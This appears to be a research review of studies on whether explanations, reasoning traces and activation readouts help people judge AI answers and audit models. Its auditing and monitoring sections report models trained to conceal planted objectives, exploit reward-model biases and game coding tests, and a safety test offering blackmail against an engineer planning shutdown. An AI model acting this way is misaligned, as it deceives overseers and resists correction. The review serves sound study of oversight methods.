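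None of these quizzes measured whether people used a model more wisely afterward. Two other studies cited by Lincroft and colleagues did, with conflicting results. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave people a short explanation of how a model works and where it fails. It did not reduce how often they adopted incorrect recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that a two-hour workshop improved how students rephrased their questions and how accurately they judged the model's responses. The experiments with PatchLens and Transformer Explainer ended with the quiz and survey, so they cannot show which result to expect when users return to an ordinary chatbot that doesn't display activations.

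## Do written reasons help people catch a model's errors?

Users of an ordinary chatbot see its answer, usually with a few sentences of justification and sometimes with the reasoning trace the model wrote first, but they don't see its activations. Many of them think this text shows how the model works. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its written reasons as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. One considered a citation an explanation because it implied that the information had come from that source.

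Experiments on a model's written reasons are only indirect evidence about readouts of its internals, because the reasons are part of its output. But a plain-language summary of a readout is also a few fluent sentences that most readers can't check, so people may well respond to both in similar ways.

### Exam problems that few participants could solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry, so they could follow an explanation, but the researchers expected that few could solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning traces are public, and earned 25 cents for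 each answer they judged correctly.

One group of 25 people saw only the answers. A second group saw the answers with R1's full trace, and a third saw them with a short summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations written by a different model. One group's explanations argued that the answer was correct, and the other's gave reasons for and against it. The table shows the published acceptance rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

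| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (H) | Incorrect answers accepted (F) | Discrimination, d′ | Leaning, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

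Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments both for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits the one-sided arguments best, since people who read them accepted more correct and incorrect answers, but it doesn't fit the traces. People who read a trace accepted many more of the correct answers and almost exactly the same share of the incorrect ones, so their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was the highest of the five groups.

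The traces did not help people catch errors. People accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers with or without them. The traces seem to have made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones but also more willing to accept any answer, and for wrong answers the two effects cancelled out. People who read arguments for and against an answer could tell correct from wrong about as well as those who read traces, but they were no more willing to accept answers than people who saw no explanation. They therefore accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than that group.

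The paper's measure of false trust also counts against its conclusion. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas F is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their results, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent with one-sided arguments, 41.9 percent with traces and 40.9 percent with arguments for and against. They attribute the high figure in the no-explanation group to its limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little.

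None of the evidence on discrimination is strong, because the groups were small. Each F in the table is based on about 100 judgments. Showing arguments for and against lowered F by 7 points compared with no explanation, but a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 21-point drop to a 7-point rise. For the increase in d′ with traces, the interval is about −0.1 to 0.9. The best-supported difference is the 15-point rise in correct answers accepted with traces, with an interval of 2 to 28 points. All these intervals treat each judgment as independent, although each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

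All four kinds of explanation produced a higher d′ than no explanation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all four were compared with the same 25 people. If those people happened to judge unusually badly, every explanation would look helpful. The researchers would have needed about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point drop in F.

### The explanations people found helpful

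After each answer, Palod and colleagues asked whether the text had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 percent of the traces. But the model that wrote the arguments had been given only the question and the answer, so the arguments contained no information about how R1 had worked.

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how people judged the answers when they did and did not find the text helpful:

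| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, found helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, found unhelpful | 53% | 22% |
| Arguments for and against, found helpful | 73% | 45% |

When people found a trace helpful, they nearly always accepted the answer. Most of their success in telling right answers from wrong ones came when they found the trace unhelpful. Perhaps a confused trace is a useful warning. If so, a company that turns its model's traces into neat summaries may be removing that warning. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

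These figures are the best argument for presenting both sides. People could find the text helpful and still reject more than half of the wrong answers. They had to decide between two cases, whereas someone reading a trace only has to follow along. But the model had to produce objections even when the answer was right. For one correct solution to an integral, it listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, without saying that R1 had made any of them. Objections like these could lead people to reject correct answers, and it's unclear how well lay readers can tell a possible mistake from an actual one.

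The best kind of explanation may also depend on what people know. When participants thought they might solve a problem given more time, false trust was lowest with arguments for and against (35.7 percent). When they said they couldn't solve it, false trust was lowest with traces (43.9 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for no explanation). These subgroups are even smaller than the main groups, so the difference may not be real.

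### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations of factual answers in a larger experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictitious model named Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Everyone saw all four combinations with both right and wrong answers.

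| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with incorrect answers | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in an earlier test had answered incorrectly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the low scores themselves.

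Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with incorrect ones by 4.6 points, and they conclude that explanations increase reliance on both. The 4.6-point rise could be chance on its own, but when people already had sources, adding an explanation also raised agreement with correct answers by 6.5 points and with incorrect ones by 8.7. Explanations clearly made people more inclined to agree, and there's little sign that they helped people recognize errors. Steyvers and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, similarly found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

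When explanations came without sources, participants rated the justification almost the same for wrong answers (5.51 on a seven-point scale) as for right ones (5.52). When explanations came with sources, they rated it lower for wrong answers (5.44) than for right ones (5.99). Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions, which are one of the easiest ways to discover a mistake. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants wrote a follow-up question 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the answer came with an explanation.

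Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with correct answers and lowering it with incorrect ones. The difference between these effects was statistically clear (p = 0.002). This makes sense because people can use a link to check a claim against something the model didn't write. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect that those who clicked were already more careful. The sources were also real and relevant, which is not always true of the links a chatbot provides.

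People caught more errors when an explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with most of the wrong answers. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3 percent of the others (p = 0.002). They also rated the contradictory explanations as weaker justifications (5.13 compared with 5.59). However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

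### Notes that differ between good and bad answers

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports a small experiment in which explanations helped people choose better answers. Twenty-one crowd workers compared pairs of answers from a system that looks up documents before it writes. The researchers had made one answer in each pair worse, for example by having the model write it without looking up documents. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with a truthful note attached to each answer. The note might be a list of supporting passages for a good answer, or a warning that a bad answer had no traceable origin.

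Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Six workers supplied 180 of the comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Still, we would expect this result from notes that change with the quality of the answer, as the hypothetical recall gauge does. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants found explanations without sources equally good whatever the quality of the answer.

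The notes could be accurate because Łajewska and Balog knew which answers they had made worse. A chatbot would have to detect its own weak answers, which is harder. Even with the notes, workers often preferred an inferior answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion.

### Text that explains a chart

Companies can also use a language model to explain a chart about another AI system. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people and seven charts, including a heat map showing which parts of a circuit board had led a system to suspect a defect. The charts relate a system's inputs to its predictions and do not show activations, but many public explanations of internals also pair a picture with plain text. Everyone rated each chart once by itself and once with an explanation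 written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose for all seven charts, and rose most among people who seldom used such tools. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar.

The experiment can't show whether people were right to feel better informed or to trust the predictions more. The researchers did not test comprehension, and nobody had to find an error or act on a prediction. Almost all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned something from the text or may only have thought they understood it. An earlier group of 63 people had read explanations by GPT-4o, a much older model, and their ratings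 rose by at least as much (0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust). The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this result gives little reason to think that the ratings depend on the quality of the explainer.

Truss and colleagues had also told the model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy alongside its explanation. The text beside the circuit board included the claim that such heat maps had helped inspectors detect 93 percent of defects instead of 82 percent. This is a reasonable ground for greater trust, but readers can learn it without understanding the chart any better.

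*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) examined how people act on an AI system's advice when an assistant answers questions about the system's decisions. People given explanations relied more on wrong advice, and the researchers suggest this was partly because they had greater trust and felt they understood more. People who scored higher on an objective measure of understanding the system's features did make better decisions.

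### Do people notice false explanations?

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations that, unlike those in the previous experiments, were meant to deceive. They had GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, explain why true news headlines were false and why false ones were true, then selected explanations that were relevant and coherent. 589 Americans rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their ratings. Some also saw an explanation.

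On the whole, reading a deceptive explanation did not lead people to realize that the verdict was wrong. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 (p = 0.0001).

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive, because they measured how far each rating moved in either direction. If someone already rates a true headline as probably true, an honest explanation can't raise that rating much, but a deceptive one can lower it a lot.

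Participants responded to some bad reasoning. They believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the explanation's logic did not support its verdict than when the logic was valid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was not significant. People can notice a gap in the logic without knowing the facts, as with the contradiction about Brazil, but an explanation that argues validly from a false claim has no such gap. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

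Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, studied explanations that were false in another way. Their 80 participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw an AI system's predictions and could change their guesses. The system was fictional, and its predictions were right half the time. Half of the participants also saw what the researchers call "bogus" explanations, which ChatGPT wrote by justifying each prediction with a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Even when a prediction was right, the explanation of how the system had made it was invented.

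Spillner and colleagues write in their summary that fewer people followed the AI when its explanations were bogus. Seven of the 40 people in that group switched to the AI's prediction at least once, compared with ten of the 40 in the other group. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched only 8 percent of the time on average. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the experiment does not show that bogus explanations made people more cautious.

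The study does suggest that people have trouble noticing invented explanations. Participants knew that the system supposedly used only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo, and no participant pointed this out. Of the 23 who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Trust scores were slightly higher with bogus explanations (a median of −0.22 versus −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed that questionnaire.

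Explanations may have mattered more in Danry and colleagues' experiment because participants were already willing to defer to the AI. They changed their beliefs a good deal even when the AI gave a verdict without an explanation, whereas Spillner and colleagues' participants had listened to the songs, made a choice and mostly kept to it.

Spillner and colleagues' experiment is the closer parallel to an unfaithful readout, because its explanations were wrong about the system rather than about the world. But it had no faithful explanation for comparison. Palod and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues (2024) made that comparison and found that people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with faithful ones. If the same is true of readouts, the public will not be able to tell from reading a company's accounts of its model which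 ones are accurate.

### Trust and accuracy across studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI systems were and how much people trusted them. This correlation can't show whether that trust was warranted.

Researchers have also asked whether people and AI systems make better decisions together. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found explanations improved people's performance, though the effect seems to vary by task, type of explanation and expertise. People who improve with explanations may still do no better than the AI alone. Fok and Weld (2024), cited by Palod and colleagues, argue that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

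The acceptance rates from the two largest sets of results above show why this is difficult. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each experiment, where the AI was right half the time. It also gives a projection for an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, assuming people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time (projected) |
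|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 53% | 59% |
| Palod and colleagues, reasoning trace | 60% | 72% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 60% | 66% |
| Kim and colleagues, answer only | 45% | 63% |
| Kim and colleagues, explanation | 48% | 72% |
| Kim and colleagues, sources | 53% | 69% |
| Accepting every answer | 50% | 90% |

With the more accurate AI, people make better decisions with traces than with arguments for and against, and better decisions with explanations than with sources. This is mainly because traces and explanations make people accept more answers, most of which are now right. All the groups would still do much worse than someone who accepted every answer. The real gap might be smaller, because people would probably accept more answers once they learned how accurate the AI was.

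For people to improve on an AI that is right a share *p* of the time, the errors they catch must outnumber the correct answers they reject:

(1 − p) × (1 − F) > p × (1 − H)

If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and people catch half of its errors, rejecting more than about one in 18 of its correct answers means they reject more correct answers than wrong ones. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rejected one in four correct answers, even with the full reasoning trace.

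## Are engineers and auditors misled too?

Most of the people in these experiments were laypeople. If engineers and auditors can tell a sound readout from a faulty one, the public could rely on their judgment instead of a company's blog post. The studies of specialists are mostly several years old and used explanations of simpler AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence about today's readouts. Recent audits use language models' activations, but in most of the published tests an AI agent does the auditing, so those tests are better evidence of how well the tools work than of how well people use them.

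### Specialists and older explanations

Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that the data scientists they studied trusted interpretability tools too much. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports slightly more favorable results. Most of its ten machine-learning practitioners successfully used a new explanation tool on a practical task, but they struggled with ideas the tool depended on, such as how common each possible answer is before any evidence is considered. The researchers recommend tutorials even for experienced practitioners.

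Technical training changes how people respond to an explanation, but it doesn't necessarily make them more critical. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a case study in which people with technical knowledge of computing responded differently from others to the same explanations, especially in their confidence and in how understandable they found them. In later research, Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without AI training both read meaning into numbers and written rationales.

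An explanation that closely matches a model's decisions can also mislead specialists. Suppose a model bases its bail recommendations partly on race. Because race and postcode often go together, an explanation that mentions only postcodes might predict most of the recommendations while hiding the best reason to distrust the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found that misleading explanations could lead domain experts to trust a problematic model. Knowing the field well helps little here, because the missing fact is about the model.

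Specialists often don't know which fault to look for, either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on planted flaws in their data, such as a blurred background. They tried three kinds of explanation: highlights on important inputs, scores for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. None reliably revealed a flaw the user did not already suspect, and the highlights sometimes pointed to a flaw in models that did not depend on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and concludes that some explanations may detect unknown flaws. The disagreement may partly be about scoring, because researchers had no agreed way to compare explanations.

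These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed. In 2020, an engineer typically had a chart relating a model's inputs to its prediction. Today, an auditor can read sentences about a language model's activations, written by the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. Anthropic told the public that earlier tools produced complex objects for trained researchers to interpret, while the new method "does speak for itself". Auditors who read these sentences have no chart to misread, but they may still not know what to look for.

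### Searching a model for a hidden aim

In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams of people search a language model for an objective the researchers had planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The researchers had trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model had learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

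Three successes out of four suggest that skilled people can find a hidden aim. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a version of the same model in 2026, say that success in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. An outside auditor may not have that access. And a team that finds incriminating documents in that data has not shown that it can read an aim from the model's activations.

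Human teams are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the job to an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with the model in every condition, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per condition. Each time, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

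| What the agent had | Runs in which it found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
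| Chat, plus "honesty steering" of the target's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text, not the target's internals. The five tools that read or change activations helped with the easiest targets, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On these targets, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference when the target had learned from example conversations instead. With stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

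Some individual results were more encouraging. One target was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into units called features. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, it noticed in 14 runs. But it also noticed in 15 runs when a helper model wrote openings for the target's answers, so reading the internals wasn't necessary even in this case.

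Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that surfaced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, where the agent never tried it. At other times the tool distracted the agent. After reading summaries of safety tests, the agent questioned its target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

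The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to see what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the expected tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a good clue, features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. So a tool that works on its own doesn't necessarily help an auditor.

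A more capable agent, or a person, might close some of this gap. But the planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Because every target had a planted behavior, the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor accuses a sound model. The calculation for a clean readout also requires that rate. This omission matters more because the agent gets ten guesses and could succeed while making nine false accusations.

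Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results for descriptions written in sentences. They gave the model with the reward-model biases to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With natural language autoencoders, the agent could discover that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases, even without access to any training data. The researchers had not reliably managed this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders did not help. When the agent could search only the early training documents, it did well by searching alone, and adding the descriptions did not improve its results.

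The agent also had help that a real auditor would lack, because the researchers built the tool for a layer where earlier work had already located the model's representation of reward-model bias. A version built for a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never the idea that connected them. An auditor who doesn't know what the model is hiding would have no obvious way to choose the right layer.

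Anthropic's researchers used the tool more cautiously when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it believed the user's first language was Russian. The researchers searched the training data and found questions that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. In another case, Claude ignored a calculator's result of 492 and reported 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method supported their account of how Claude had reached 491.

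In both cases, expertise seems to have helped mainly because the researchers knew other ways to check a description. Neither case shows that they could recognize a false description just by reading it.

### Three ways a readout can be convincing and wrong

A label can fit the examples that researchers chose and still be wrong. To name a feature, a person or a language model usually looks at the texts that activate it most strongly. If the top 20 all contain lies, the feature might be named "deception" even though it also responds, less strongly, to fiction, poker and magic tricks. An auditor who sees that the "deception" feature is active can't tell whether a lie or one of these other subjects activated it.

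Checking a tool on cases where its answer should be different can expose this kind of error. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a tool to describe how activations changed in fine-tuned models, each with its own target word. The tool seemed unusually good at identifying the models for "book" and "song", but for one base model, "book" also appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of models with other target words. Someone who looked only at the "book" model would have overestimated how well the tool could identify it.

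A direction can track something other than what its name suggests. For "honesty steering", Sheshadri and colleagues subtracted activations for dishonest responses from activations for honest ones, much as Karny and colleagues did for empathy. They then added the result to the target model's activations, hoping the model would reveal what it was hiding. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, apparently because the direction made them more likely to confess whether or not the confession was true. The agent followed up these false confessions, which helps explain why it did much worse with this tool than with no tool.

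Explanations written in sentences can add invented details to a correct theme. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The activation explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave several wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. A reader without the original text would have no reason to reject "Kristopher Ellis" if it were the only name given.

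### How often the sentences are wrong

Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into claims and compare each claim with the text the target model had been reading. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, reports a similar test that allowed partial credit and also gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the share of claims that failed each test.

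| Descriptions tested | Claims that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, claims about a text's theme | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, claims about people, places and other named things | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, claims about specific details | 76% |
| Four tools that Anthropic released for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models | 76.3% to 92.6% |
| Three tools that Lek and colleagues trained themselves | 77.8% to 83.7% |
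| A tool for a small Qwen model, from the 2026 post | about 92% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different models, judges and rules for dividing text into claims. The figures from Lek and colleagues may also exaggerate the problem, because a claim counts as an error if the text does not support it, and a claim that correctly describes a prediction inside the model could fail that test. But the text sometimes contradicts a description, as with Jonn Hart, and failures outnumber successes even in the best row for named things and details.

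The descriptions still contain a lot of real information. Lek and colleagues gave another language model only a description and asked it to choose the text's true continuation from ten options. With descriptions from the four released tools, the model chose correctly 96.6 to 99.0 percent of the time. A reader can therefore learn roughly what a passage is about from a description even when most of its claims are wrong, but an auditor who needs to know whether a model intended to hide evidence cannot safely rely on one sentence of it.

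The errors persist because of what the training rewards. The first copy of the model, which writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, earns more the closer the second copy's rebuilt activation *ĥ*(*z*) comes to the original:

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The formula doesn't compare *z* with the truth. If the first copy regularly writes a wrong but related name for one kind of activation, the second can learn what that name stands for, and the formula won't penalize the error. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls such wording "grounded but false".

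A high reconstruction score is poor evidence that a description is true. In the post on robustness, researchers began training a tool with descriptions they had asked Claude to make false. After training, 99.3 percent of the tool's claims were implausible, yet it recovered 68 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a tool trained normally. Its descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of its success.

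A true statement can also earn no reward. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point in any of four directions, say north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" correctly rules out half the possibilities. But the second copy has to give a single answer, and east and west average to zero, so its best guess is no closer than it was without the description. Lek and colleagues propose a training method that can reward such partial information. In their tests, it kept most of the gain in useful content while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

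Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes the errors worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the error rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that errors and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 in three models. In the post on robustness, the share of a normal tool's claims that were plausible fell from 21 to 7.6 percent over the main stage of training.

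### Can an auditor identify the false sentences?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest trusting themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring positions in the text. Both rules are sensible, but the researchers tested them on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model believes or intends. Nobody has known answers against which to check claims about beliefs or intentions, so we don't know whether the rules work for them.

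Reconstruction might offer an automatic check, since a false account of an activation should rebuild it less accurately than a true one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with a score based on reconstruction. The true account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false, it scored higher only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. An auditor could use such a score to confirm that a description belongs to a particular conversation, but it would be little help in finding the false sentence.

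Even a description that passes every check against the text may not reveal anything about the model's thinking. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a common objection, that the tool writing the description may only be rewording the text near the activation. Researchers can test this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. If a description names the word, the tool can't have copied it from the conversation. These tools sometimes recover such words, which shows that they can do more than copy, but not that they do so in every description.

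Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims with a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate and did not get meaningfully worse on most other tests. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which made it easy to avoid being wrong but left an auditor with little to investigate.

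They also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the target model could not report itself. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. This suggests that the activations held information that the model could not easily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen with the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may learn more by having it read the transcript than from the descriptions.

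Reading a model's activations may add little to what the transcript shows about the causes of its behavior. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, could help predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know why a model misbehaved, because an explanation of the cause should help predict how the model would have behaved under different conditions.

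### Useful for monitoring, but not as the main defense

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That judgment fits the error rates. A description that mentions misleading a grader can give investigators good reason to look more closely, even if half its details are wrong. If it proves false, they lose some time. But if the monitor is the main defense, they also have to trust it when it finds nothing.

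Such monitors may still be worth using because the alternatives may be getting worse. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

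Cost also limits how much a monitor can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that describing every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so they usually examine a sample. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The researchers sampled 50 positions in each response, and the descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test less often than Claude's written responses did. Even descriptions of positions right beside a written suspicion did not mention it. An auditor who relied on the descriptions would have missed suspicions that were written in the transcript.

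## What do simplified accounts of AI do to policymakers' confidence?

Legislators and other officials rarely look at a readout themselves. They hear about it from a company, a journalist or an adviser who has chosen the finding and put it into plain words. No well-known experiment has measured how confident policymakers become in a model's safety after being given an account of its internals, though a less prominent one may exist. The available evidence is indirect, because either the participants were not policymakers or the researchers measured something other than confidence.

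### Attention, advice and explanations

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, compares emails that told a story with emails that gave expert information. In a summary for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), they report that stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did. They also report that arguments about ethical harm worked as well as arguments about economic competitiveness, whatever the legislator's party.

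The experiment can't show how the emails affected anyone's confidence, because an office that engages with one may come away reassured, worried or better informed. But the most memorable findings about model internals are stories about a single case, such as Claude settling on "rabbit" before writing the line. If legislators are as willing to read such a story as a table of error rates, many will learn what the method found once without learning how often it fails.

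Officials who work with AI systems may also trust advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) distinguishes automation bias, in which people follow a computer and neglect other evidence, from the tendency to stick to a conclusion they already prefer. It reports that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgment. In two other experiments, people followed an algorithm's prediction of a teacher's performance no more readily than a human expert's. They were more likely to follow either prediction when it was of low performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If policymakers treat readouts the same way, a readout that shows no problems will mostly persuade those who already thought the model was safe.

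Researchers have measured trust more directly among citizens. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen tested the effects of accessibility (whether outsiders can inspect a government algorithm) and explainability (whether the authority explains the decision). Participants read about a denied visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's database of replications, Fang and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations increased trust, but unlike the original study, they found that accessibility mattered too.

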